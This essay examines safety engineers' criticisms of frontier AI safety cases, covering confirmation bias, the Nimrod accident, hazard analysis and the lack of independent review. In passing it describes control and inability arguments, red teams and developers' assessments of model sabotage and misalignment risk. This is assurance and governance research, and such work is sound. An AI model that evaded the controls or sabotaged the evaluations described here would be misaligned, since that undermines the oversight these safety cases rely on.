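# Safety engineers' criticism of frontier AI safety cases: that they are informal and untested

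## What a safety case is and how frontier AI developers adopted it

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept a system as safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides whether the system may go into service. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have used safety cases for decades. In 2024 researchers proposed that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) do the same, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote versions of the idea into their safety policies. Engineers from the older industries have objected to the AI versions, mostly because they find them informal and untested.

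A safety case differs from a stack of test reports because it includes an argument that the system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case no longer holds. A developer that has followed every recommended practice still has no safety case until it explains why those practices make the system safe enough. The system is presumed unsafe unless the developer's argument is convincing.

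### An insulin pump in two notations

Richard Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and most of its terms need precise definitions. "The pump" means the model in one design document. "Routine use" means the use described in the user's guide, so the case does not cover a nurse loading the pump with another drug. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from each hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP, the British legal test under which an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A hazard log lists three ways the pump could hurt someone: blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection.

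Suppose, to carry the example down to evidence, that the manufacturer relies on a limiter that stops the pump at the prescribed maximum dose. In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation that links each claim to its evidence through a stated argument, one branch of the case would read:

- Claim: the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- Argument: the hazard log covers every credible way the pump could harm a patient, so a pump that controls each of those hazards is adequately safe.
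- Subclaim: the risk of dangerously low blood sugar is ALARP. (High blood sugar and infection get subclaims of their own.)
- Argument: the pump can push blood sugar too low only by giving too much insulin, and the limiter prevents that.
- Evidence: bench-test records in which the limiter stopped delivery every time.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) puts the same material into a diagram that breaks a top safety goal into subgoals, each ending in evidence. A rectangle at the top holds the goal "the pump is adequately safe for routine use", and small boxes beside it define the pump, routine use and adequate safety. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy, which is to deal with the logged hazards one by one. Three more rectangles hang from the parallelogram, one for each hazard, and a circle under the low-blood-sugar rectangle refers to the limiter's test records. GSN differs from CAE mainly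 in emphasis, since a GSN strategy describes how a goal splits, while a CAE argument explains why the lower items support the upper one.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or an inference. The pump case has one, since a patient who takes a correct dose and then skips lunch can also end up with dangerously low blood sugar. This doesn't weaken the bench tests themselves, but it breaks the inference from the tests to the claim, which Hawkins calls undercutting. A rebuttal attacks the claim itself, and an example would be a hospital record of an overdose from the same pump. Neither notation rules out defeaters. Hawkins notes that both are based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account from the 1950s of arguments that make a conclusion probable without proving it.

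### From nuclear licensing to cars

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after the reactor fire at Windscale. The disaster that did the most to spread them was the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that offshore operators write safety cases, and that regime began in the early 1990s.

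Peter Wilkinson, who worked on the offshore regime for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains the reasoning behind it in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Offshore installations differ widely in design and in who runs them, and the technology was changing fast, so rule-writers could never have kept up.

Defence adopted safety cases for similar reasons. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* makes the operator, who understands the system, responsible for managing risk, rather than relying on rules alone. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, is the standard example of a bad one. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes that the standards EN 50129 for rail and ISO 26262 for cars also call for safety cases.

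### Prescriptive and goal-based regulation

Regulators have two broad approaches to dangerous technology. In prescriptive regulation, they specify design features or procedures that everyone must follow. In goal-based regulation, they set the safety goal and leave the developer to argue how the system meets it, usually in a safety case.

Nancy Leveson (2014) gives examples of prescriptive and goal-based rules in *NYTimes*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list about an article in that newspaper. Leveson is a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the best-known critic of safety cases. Electrical codes are prescriptive because they pass on designs that engineers learned to use from past accidents. A rule that an aircraft's navigation system must fix its position to within ten nautical miles, with a set probability, is goal-based because the manufacturer can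 choose how to meet it.

US civil aviation relies mainly on prescriptive regulation. For many years the main guidelines for aircraft software were DO-178B, which DO-178C succeeded in 2012. Leveson classifies DO-178B as a prescriptive standard for the development process. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, calls it a standard based on objectives in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), because it fixes what a manufacturer must achieve and produce but leaves open how. It sets out 66 objectives, such as reviews, tests and the tracing of requirements into code. All 66 apply to software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, and 28 apply to software at the fourth of its five criticality levels. On either description, the manufacturer shows that it has done what the guidelines ask, and does not have to write its own argument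 for why doing so makes the software safe.

According to Rushby, the committee that wrote the standard in effect had that argument while deciding what evidence to require, but did not write it down. A good standard therefore draws on a great deal of shared experience and sets a solid minimum. It also changes slowly and can fit a new kind of system badly without anyone noticing, because the only test is whether the evidence satisfies the standard. A safety case can fit one system exactly, but its writers lack the collective support that builds up around a standard.

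Real regimes combine the two kinds of rule. Cullen wanted both offshore. Les Chambers, an engineer, had written the safety case for an environmental control system on an underground railway in Asia. In the mailing-list thread, he told Leveson that the standards on that project prescribed the engineering process in detail and also required a safety case.

Nobody has shown convincingly which approach prevents more accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence of their benefits. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that the published North Sea figures did not support her claim. He preferred a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved the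 identification and control of hazards. But he also granted that major disasters are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to isolate the effect of a safety case. Leveson fairly points out that Britain's good record on workplace safety, which defenders of safety cases cite, began about a century before safety cases did. The AI researchers who took up safety cases in 2024 were therefore adopting a method that practitioners trusted but whose effect on safety had never been cleanly tested.

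### How the idea reached AI

Two papers brought safety cases to frontier AI. The earlier, from March 2024, is by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, who noticed that proposals for AI regulation kept asking developers for evidence of safety without spelling out what the evidence should look like. For them a safety case is a rationale that the probability of a catastrophe, over a set period of deployment, stays below an acceptable threshold. They offer 0.1% as an example. They adapted their procedure from Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system's parts can fail and what follows from each failure. The developer

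1. describes everything it means to deploy, including software and staff as well as models;
2. turns "no catastrophe" into specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers;
3. justifies its assumptions about the setting;
4. divides the whole into subsystems;
5. argues that no subsystem is likely to cause one of those outcomes alone;
6. argues the same for subsystems acting together.

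Clymer and colleagues also sorted the available arguments into four families. An inability argument is that the model lacks the capabilities to cause the harm. A control argument is that safeguards around the model would prevent the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but reliably will not. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the families in that order as models grew stronger.

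Inability arguments matter most for the early AI cases. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted model. It then designs simpler proxy tasks that anyone who could cause the harm should be able to do, and the model fails them even after training aimed at making it succeed. The developer must also claim that such training brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not gain the ability later, and that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers would be. Clymer and colleagues singled out the last premise as hard to justify, since no red team thinks of everything.

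Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, followed in October 2024 with a paper aimed more at companies and governments. They linked safety cases to developers' safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and list the precautions that apply once a model crosses one. A safety case concerns a single system. It can draw on the framework, but must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays under the thresholds is safe enough. By then, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks, and four had done so.

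Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day, because the methods it would need were still open research problems. It set out to write partial safety cases and look for flaws in them, working with two frontier developers and several research groups.

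Google DeepMind has kept the term and given safety cases a formal role. Its first framework called for a "safety case with red team validation" at one level of precaution. In an update, Google DeepMind (2025) said that a corporate governance body would review the safety case for any model with a critical capability, and that the model would go to general release only if that body approved. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes a safety case at that point, but now as a supplement to inform the company's assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after all controls.

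Anthropic has shifted to different terms. Its policy previously required an "affirmative case" about misalignment, the danger of a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, once a model could automate enough AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Later that month it rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, in which it quantifies risk across all its deployed models.

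### Sketches, templates, research cases and release documents

People call several different kinds of document "safety cases", and a criticism that is fair to one may be unfair to another. A safety case sketch is an outline of what a case could look like, written for research and not to support an actual decision. Buhl and colleagues include one for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters. The sketch sets a limit of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. They say they do not claim such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

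A template is more reusable because it fixes the structure of the argument and leaves the developer to fill in the facts about its own model. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* uses CAE notation to set out an argument that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The argument divides that risk by attacker, method and target, selects the easiest attacks, and uses hacking exercises that the model should fail as proxies for them. AISI called the template a proof of concept and said a full case would also need arguments about the company, for instance that its staff have the right training.

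A published research case goes further by arguing about a real system with real test results, but no release decision depends on it. The main example is the case Google DeepMind published, which safety engineers later criticized. A safety case used in a release decision is the kind that Google DeepMind's governance body is supposed to approve or reject. It is the only one of these that matches what an offshore operator sends to the regulator, although the reviewer at Google DeepMind works for the company that wrote the case.

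### The critics and what they object to

Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both recommend safety cases partly because older industries use them. This gives engineers from those industries obvious grounds to criticize AI safety cases, though they do not all want the same thing.

Leveson rejects safety cases as a basis for regulation. Her main text is a working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Wilkinson doubted that it amounted to a case against the method, and thought most of its recommendations were already normal practice in Britain and Australia. But Leveson later described it on the mailing list as "my paper arguing against safety cases". She reported that some of the American companies pushing for safety cases saw them as a way around rigorous procedural standards. She also doubted that US regulators had the people to judge such arguments or would get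 the money to hire them. Leveson was writing before frontier AI, about aircraft, oil and submarines, and other people have since applied her critique to language models. Buhl and colleagues were among the first, citing her among those who warn that safety cases can give false assurance.

Researchers at the University of York and at City St George's, University of London, are more favorable to safety cases. They have spent their careers working on them and want AI developers to do them properly. Hawkins treats Leveson's complaints as faults of practice that a better process can fix, and his York colleagues Feakins, Habli and Morgan say much the same about AI safety cases. Robin Bloomfield, at City St George's, has worked with Rushby to develop Assurance 2.0, a method that requires a search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) until no credible doubt remains that could change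 the conclusion.

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf instead criticizes the levels of acceptable risk that AI firms set for themselves. A developer could meet all of York's demands about structure and still be open to her criticism if no outside body would have accepted the level of risk that its safety case treats as acceptable.

The critics' objections to frontier AI safety cases come to five:

1. A developer who sets out to argue that its system is safe will tend to find that it is.
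2. The AI versions lack a systematic analysis of hazards and a sound argument from evidence to claim, and developers write them after the model already exists.
3. The confidence they offer falls far short of what nuclear power and aviation demand.
4. Where engineers have attacked an AI safety case, the exercise has stayed illustrative.
5. No regulator with the power to refuse has ever judged one.

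## Confirmation bias: the argument that safety cases find what they set out to find

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence that supports a conclusion already held. Nancy Leveson thinks safety cases are highly vulnerable to it because an engineer who is asked to argue that a system is safe will find an argument that it is. In the 2011 working paper, she uses the term "safety case" only for documents that argue why a system is safe. She therefore objects to what the writer sets out to prove, and her objection might not apply to a document that listed the hazards and recorded what someone had done about each.

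### The argument and the remedy

Across the paper, a set of slides and her posts to the engineers' mailing list, the argument runs like this:

1. Whether or not a system is safe, an engineer can always find evidence that it is.
2. People who set out to prove a system safe concentrate on that evidence, and interpret it in favour of their goal.
3. Reviewers have the same bias as the people who wrote the case.
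4. Safety cases therefore tend to err towards approval, and a regulator who relies on them will let unsafe systems through.

The first two steps come from Leveson's slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, and the third from the summary she posted in February 2014. There she concludes that, unless someone finds a way to combat the bias, safety cases will work less well than prescriptive rules based on past experience. She also reports that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect.

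She proposes that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead. If they try hard and fail, they have learned something about the system, which they may not do by successfully arguing that it is safe, because such arguments may just be easy to write.

Leveson goes further on regulation and would not certify anything on the basis of an argument for safety. She prefers MIL-STD-882, an American defence standard that requires a list of safety tasks, including hazard analysis, and a plan for applying them, though she doesn't claim it is perfect. Her two proposals support different policies, however. If reversing the question removes most of the bias, a regulator could keep safety cases and require their writers to reverse the question.

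### The Nimrod

Leveson's main example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary (reposted by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), he concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot duct in the same bay. In about 1969, 1979 and 1989, manufacturers had introduced the design flaws that made this possible.

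Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod's "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not disclose how much work it had left undone. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed the work off without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

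Haddon-Cave thought the process had been fatally undermined by a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he told a conference of nuclear engineers that the military regime had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Its safety cases argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, so they tended to become self-fulfilling prophecies. He was wary of GSN for a similar reason. The diagram starts from the goal that the system is safe, so its writer has to take care that the logic produces the answer and not the other way round. This concern is very close to Leveson's second step.

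*Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (Ayoub, Chang and colleagues, 2013) also treats the Nimrod safety case as an example of confirmation bias, since people built and reviewed it believing that past success meant safety. But bias explains only part of the failure. Hazard H73 was on the list, yet the people responsible failed to analyse it, hid the gap from the customer, and rated the risk as tolerable on a basis that Haddon-Cave found manifestly inadequate. Leaving 40% of the hazards open was a failure to finish the work, and concealing that was closer to deception than to bias. The ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and the project team had given the task to a fairly junior person without adequate supervision.

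In her slides, Leveson overstates the investigation's view of safety cases by saying it gave them "primary responsibility" for the accident. Haddon-Cave wrote that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, bring them in-house and rename them "Risk Cases", so that people would think about managing risk and stop assuming safety. In the 2017 speech he called them "invaluable". In *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, testimony that the MIT Energy Initiative put online, Leveson makes the milder and more defensible claim that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident.

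One example of the bias, however clear, would not show that the method fails in general. Accident inquiries start from a crash, so they don't examine the safety cases that prevented one, for example by leading somebody to move a pipe. Judging the method would require knowing how often safety cases miss a hazard like H73 and how often the alternatives do. The Nimrod provides a little evidence about the alternatives. Its design flaws all dated from before the 2002 regulations, so the airworthiness arrangements that preceded the safety case had left all of them in place for more than ten years, and two of them for more than twenty.

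Wilkinson complained that Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod safety case, which he regarded as a seriously flawed version of the model. But if every failed safety case is dismissed as not a proper one, no failure can count against the method. Other safety cases also had similar faults. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general, and noted that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Rail operators wrote their cases mainly to comply with the regulations. One former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The problem therefore recurs in at least two industries, though a list of complaints isn't enough to calculate a failure rate.

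### Writers who look for support

Taken literally, Leveson's first step is true but doesn't prove much. Evidence for safety is easy to find because it need not be conclusive. The maker of the insulin pump can produce genuine records showing that the limiter stopped the pump every time, yet a patient who skips lunch can still collapse. Tracy White, who has written several safety cases, accepted that a writer sets out to argue for safety and would hardly begin otherwise. But in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a later thread on the same mailing list, White (2014) wrote that "you can only make a claim that the evidence supports". That is a sound rule for an honest writer, but it doesn't help with evidence that the writer never thought to look for.

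Wilkinson replied to the first step that prescriptive rules have the same problem. A company can show that it followed the rules, but somebody still has to infer that this makes the system safe. He is right, so the first step alone can't favour prescription. Leveson can reply that a prescriptive standard is based on experience and that the applicant doesn't get to choose the argument. Her case then depends mostly on the second step, the claim that applicants who can choose their argument will choose badly.

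Chris Hobbs, an engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, has produced the most direct evidence on this. He ran an experiment to find out whether the notation used to write a safety case influences the structure of its argument. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), he later cited the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, since an analyst who uses GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. The modest wording seems right, because notation can change the structure of an argument without causing analysts to miss more hazards, and the hazards are what matter for safety.

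QNX prepared safety cases for its operating system in 2010 and then every year from 2012 to 2016. Each time it wrote the argument twice, once in GSN for the external auditors and once as a Bayesian belief network, a graph of claims with probabilities attached, to convince its own safety engineers. The auditors were satisfied every time. For the 2018 certification, QNX kept GSN but had engineers instead record every doubt they could think of about the system's safety, and then try to eliminate each one.

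They found more than twenty problems that the earlier safety cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others took time to fix, and QNX had to send its certification body thirteen formal requests, each time admitting a problem in meeting the standard and setting out a plan to resolve it.

One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automated code check whenever they submit a change for review. In earlier years the safety engineers had asked programmers whether they followed this rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. In 2018 the engineers asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when someone had not followed it. Some programmers said that when a reviewer sent a change back for correction, the new version did not always come with new results. This had bothered them for some time, but it had never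 seemed serious enough to report. Another doubt concerned tests in which QNX injects faults into the core of the operating system. The engineers could not rule out that these faults differed from the random errors that occur in real use, and they did turn out to differ.

This is decent evidence for Leveson's second step and for the remedy, because the company and the product stayed the same and the six earlier safety cases serve as a rough baseline. But it is one company's account of its own work, without a comparison group, and a seventh review of the same product might have found a few more problems with any method. Hobbs doesn't connect any of the problems to an accident.

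The belief network had also failed to reveal the problems, even though that notation can represent doubt. So the question the engineers asked probably mattered more than the notation they used to record the answer. This fits Hawkins's view that existing notations are good enough and that better practice must come from the process. It is harder to reconcile with Leveson's wish to stop certifying systems on arguments for safety, because QNX got its improvement inside a safety case, using the notation Hobbs had suspected of causing the bias.

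Some defenders of safety cases concede the point about bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject several criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, but they count the risk of confirmation bias among the criticisms that are credible and deserve consideration. All three work at the University of York, where much of the founding research on safety cases took place, so they had little to gain from the concession.

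### Reviewers who share the bias

Leveson's evidence for the third step is weaker. On the mailing list she described a new air traffic control standard that many agencies and experts on both sides of the Atlantic had produced and vetted. Her research project easily found important cases that the supporting analysis had missed, and she thought its probabilities for human behaviour were made up. But she blamed much of this on the methods of analysis, which assumed that accidents happen only when components fail. Reviewers who had learned the same methods would have missed the same cases even if they had tried hard to find fault.

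Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, doubted that "confirmation bias" was the right name for this. He used the term for someone who believes something, acts on it, and comes to believe it more firmly just because nothing goes wrong. His example was the local vicar, who rides fast downhill to church on a child's mountain bike with poor brakes and has so far never met a car at the junction. Leveson (2014), in the same *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* thread, correctly replied that psychologists do not define it that way. Ayoub and colleagues, following her 2011 paper, define it as people's tendency to favour information that confirms what they already think, whether or not the information is true.

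As Ladkin describes Leveson's worry, a reviewer receives hundreds of pages, can't follow half of the mathematics, and reads at the end that the system is acceptably safe. Believing that conclusion is then close to an act of faith. Leveson tells a similar story about a European regulator who relied on applicants' calculations of probability because, he said, systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail. She asked how he could know whether the calculations were right, and he had no answer. The problem in both stories is deference more than bias. Telling such a reviewer to look for flaws would not do much good, because the reviewer lacks the expertise to recognise them.

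Ladkin also asked why, if bias is such a big problem, civil aviation doesn't suffer from it "in spades". The US Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of the checking of compliance data to designated engineering representatives, who may be on the manufacturer's payroll. Tom Ferrell, an aviation consultant, answered that different representatives and government specialists look at most of the data and in effect check each other's work. At least one of them is supposed to be free of cost and schedule pressure. Ferrell said the system breaks down under political pressure, or when people check the format of the documents instead of the technical content. He saw no difference in this respect between aviation's present system and one built on safety cases.

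Wilkinson defends the offshore regimes in much the same way. He accepts that confirmation bias matters and says this is why Britain and Australia so strongly emphasise having a regulator rigorously challenge each safety case. He helped develop the British regime in the 1990s and was later the principal architect of Australia's offshore safety authority, so he should know how the challenge is meant to work, but he also has an interest in believing it works. He gives no figures on how often regulators sent a case back or what they found.

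If Ferrell and Wilkinson are right, the third step holds only when reviewers share the writer's deadlines or assumptions, because those reviewers also share the writer's bias. Reviewers who share neither do better. Calling a reviewer independent does not ensure this, as QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod shows.

Reviewers can also overcorrect. Ayoub and colleagues, who recommend that reviewers try to show that an argument is insufficient, warn that this invites the opposite bias, in which the reviewer expects every item to fail. They therefore ask for two judgements on each item of evidence. A reviewer might have a belief of 0.5 that the item is sufficient and 0.2 that it is insufficient, which leaves 0.3 for uncertainty. In their notation,

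m(S) + m(I) + m(U) = 1.

Suppose that two independent items support the same claim and the reviewer gives both of them those scores. One of the rules they use, Dempster's rule of combination, throws out the combinations in which one item is sufficient and the other insufficient, and rescales what is left. The conflict is K = 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The combined scores are

- m(S) = (0.5² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − K) = 0.55 / 0.8 ≈ 0.69
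- m(I) = (0.2² + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3) / (1 − K) = 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.20

Belief in the claim rises from 0.5 to about 0.69, while disbelief doesn't change. That is reasonable if the two scores are independent. If the reviewer gave both items 0.5 because the manufacturer has a good reputation, the rule counts the reputation twice and makes the bias worse. Ayoub and colleagues illustrate the method with worked examples, which don't show whether reviewers who use it catch more errors.

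### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Leveson concludes from faulty safety cases that the systems themselves are unsafe, and Ladkin noticed a gap in that step. He wrote that critics nearly always find holes in a long safety argument, yet some of the systems turn out to be acceptably safe. Leveson may well be right that most published safety cases are incorrect, but it doesn't follow that most of the systems were dangerous, or that regulators would have rejected the dangerous ones under different rules. Showing either would require accident records, which are largely inconclusive.

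Leveson points out that the industries with the best safety records, such as civil aviation, do without safety cases. Her favourite example is SUBSAFE, the safety programme the US Navy set up after losing the nuclear submarine *Thresher* in 1963. In her testimony she says that the nuclear navy lost a submarine every two or three years before SUBSAFE and has lost none since. That overlooks the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, but the navy had not certified it under SUBSAFE, and the record of the certified submarines is still impressive. Wilkinson thought the navy a poor comparison for the varied platforms of offshore oil, because it is one organisation with a few classes of submarine. Leveson herself told the mailing list that tying national accident rates to particular ways of regulating safety is "dicey at best", and the same caution applies to comparisons between industries.

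It isn't clear whether aviation is an example of safety cases or of prescriptive regulation. Ladkin counts the documents that manufacturers submit to the Federal Aviation Administration as a safety case, and a pretty good one in general, whereas Leveson classes the system as prescriptive. Supporters of either method can therefore cite aviation, the safest form of transport, as evidence for it.

Wilkinson cites North Sea figures against her unsourced claim about offshore accident rates. But as he mentions in passing, the figures start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they can't show what the regime changed.

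The 2003 Vectra review, in the passages that Wilkinson quotes, attributed the better control of offshore hazards largely to companies having to go through their operations systematically. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before. Opinions on safety culture were mixed but generally positive. Some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost, and one or two suggested that the expense could make it uneconomic to keep operating.

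This is evidence of a real benefit, and it bears on the argument about bias because a company that has never listed its hazards is worse off than one with a biased list. However, Vectra's review, as its title indicates, covered literature on *perceived* benefits and disadvantages. Confirmation bias may also incline people who have spent years and a lot of money on a safety case to think that it helped.

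Researchers have struggled to measure effects directly. When the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, funded a comparison of two regimes, the researchers could not separate the effects of the process they were studying, Verification, from those of other factors. They also lacked enough data on costs, and relied instead on interviews with the people involved.

The main review of the effectiveness of safety cases relies on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They say better studies are scarce partly because companies rarely publish safety cases or share data, and because no manager is likely to pay for assuring the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results. They also stress that most other safety activities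 lack evidence that they work. Prescriptive standards lack it too, so the gap doesn't favour Leveson's alternative.

A safety case costs money that could have gone to other safety work, so one that achieved nothing would leave people slightly worse off. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore want researchers to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances, instead of asking whether they work. They suggest observing real projects to see which of several rival accounts, including some quite negative ones, best fits how a safety case changes engineers' behaviour.

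### What changes with frontier AI

Leveson wanted advocates of safety cases to produce comparative evidence before anyone switched to them. That was a fair demand for American aviation in 2014, because the existing rules had a good record. Frontier AI has no such rules. Prescriptive standards are trusted largely because they draw on accidents that engineers have studied, and there are no decades of AI accidents to learn from. Her claim that prescription works better is therefore much weaker for frontier AI, but her claim about confirmation bias is just as strong.

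Safety case writers in other industries also profit from approval. BAE Systems was paid for the Nimrod's safety case, and every offshore operator that submits one wants to start producing oil. Wilkinson's answer to this bias was a regulator with the standing to challenge the operator, and Ferrell's was a reviewer with no stake in the schedule. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, a corporate governance body reviews the safety case for a model that the same company hopes to release. Its members may be conscientious, but they are poorly placed to provide the independence Ferrell described.

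Inability arguments, which hold that a model lacks the capabilities to cause the harm, are unusually exposed to Leveson's first step. The supporting evidence is that testers tried to get the model to do something dangerous and failed. A team that tries less hard or stops a week earlier will get more of this evidence, even if it reads every result correctly. A careless test of the insulin pump's limiter can also miss a fault, but the tester has to see the limiter stop the pump. Clymer and colleagues found it hard to justify the premise that the red team is about as good as real attackers, and that premise depends on how hard the team tries.

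On the other hand, a red team already has something like the job that Leveson recommends. Its members succeed when they get the model to do harm, so they have more reason to look for problems than people who already believed the Nimrod was safe. Bias is then less likely to affect the testing than the decisions around it, such as how much time the red team gets and which simpler tasks stand in for the real harm. A new model also has no record like the Nimrod's thirty years of successful flights to make people complacent, though a developer may start to feel like Ladkin's vicar after releasing several models without a catastrophe.

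These arguments rest on incentives and on evidence from other industries, and they do not show that confirmation bias has distorted any particular AI safety case. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates how hard that would be to show. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold for automating AI research was becoming harder to rule out, which someone determined to see only good news would probably have omitted. But its judgement that the model had not reached the threshold also suited the company, so either an honest or a biased assessor could have written the report.

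An experiment could measure this bias. Two teams would get the same model and the same test results, and one would argue that the model is safe to release while the other argued that it is not. The bias would be measured by counting the sound objections that only the second team raised. QNX did something close to this with its operating system. Outside reviewers have since tried Leveson's remedy on a published AI safety case, though they had no part in writing it.

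## What critics mean by "informal": missing hazard analysis, design record and argument structure

Neither Leveson nor the York researchers are asking for mathematical proof when they criticize safety cases as informal. Formal methods are techniques for proving that software meets a written specification. Leveson, writing with a colleague about software in general, points out that in many software accidents the program did exactly what its requirements asked, and the requirements were wrong. Such a program could be proved to meet its specification and still cause an accident, so her objection would hold even if a tool could write the proofs automatically. Feakins and colleagues doubt formal methods on more practical grounds. Engineers have long questioned how useful these methods are even for modest programs, and a large neural network with general abilities is far more complex.

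Critics complain that developers haven't searched systematically for the ways a model could cause harm, keep no record of the safety decisions they made while designing and training it, and write arguments that fail to connect evidence to claims. An AI safety case can have any one of these faults without the others.

### Hazards that nobody looked for

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, and engineers do it before and during design. Feakins and colleagues take their terms from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. In the insulin pump, the insulin is a hazard and an overdose is a hazardous event. Engineers first try to eliminate each hazard. If they can't,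 as with the insulin the pump has to deliver, they make the hazardous event less likely or less harmful and record the remaining risk.

The AI papers contain some hazard analysis. Clymer and colleagues based their six-step procedure on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, one of the older methods that Leveson criticises for assuming that accidents begin when a component fails. She helped develop an alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for ways that control over a system could become unsafe, whether or not anything has failed. Her criticism applies well to AI, since a model that correctly answers a dangerous question hasn't malfunctioned. It applies only partly to Clymer and colleagues' procedure, because the last step looks for harm from subsystems acting together.

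*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the full version of AISI's cyberattack template. The paper mentions both methods as ways to support the claim that a developer has identified every major area of risk, but it applies neither because that claim falls outside the template. For cyberattacks, it relies mainly on earlier work by other researchers and on advice from AISI.

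They then split cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones, which don't. Every attack is one or the other, so they treat the split as complete by logic and offer no evidence for it. The split is complete, but only because "novel" includes every attack nobody has thought of, and a hazard analysis is meant to make that group smaller.

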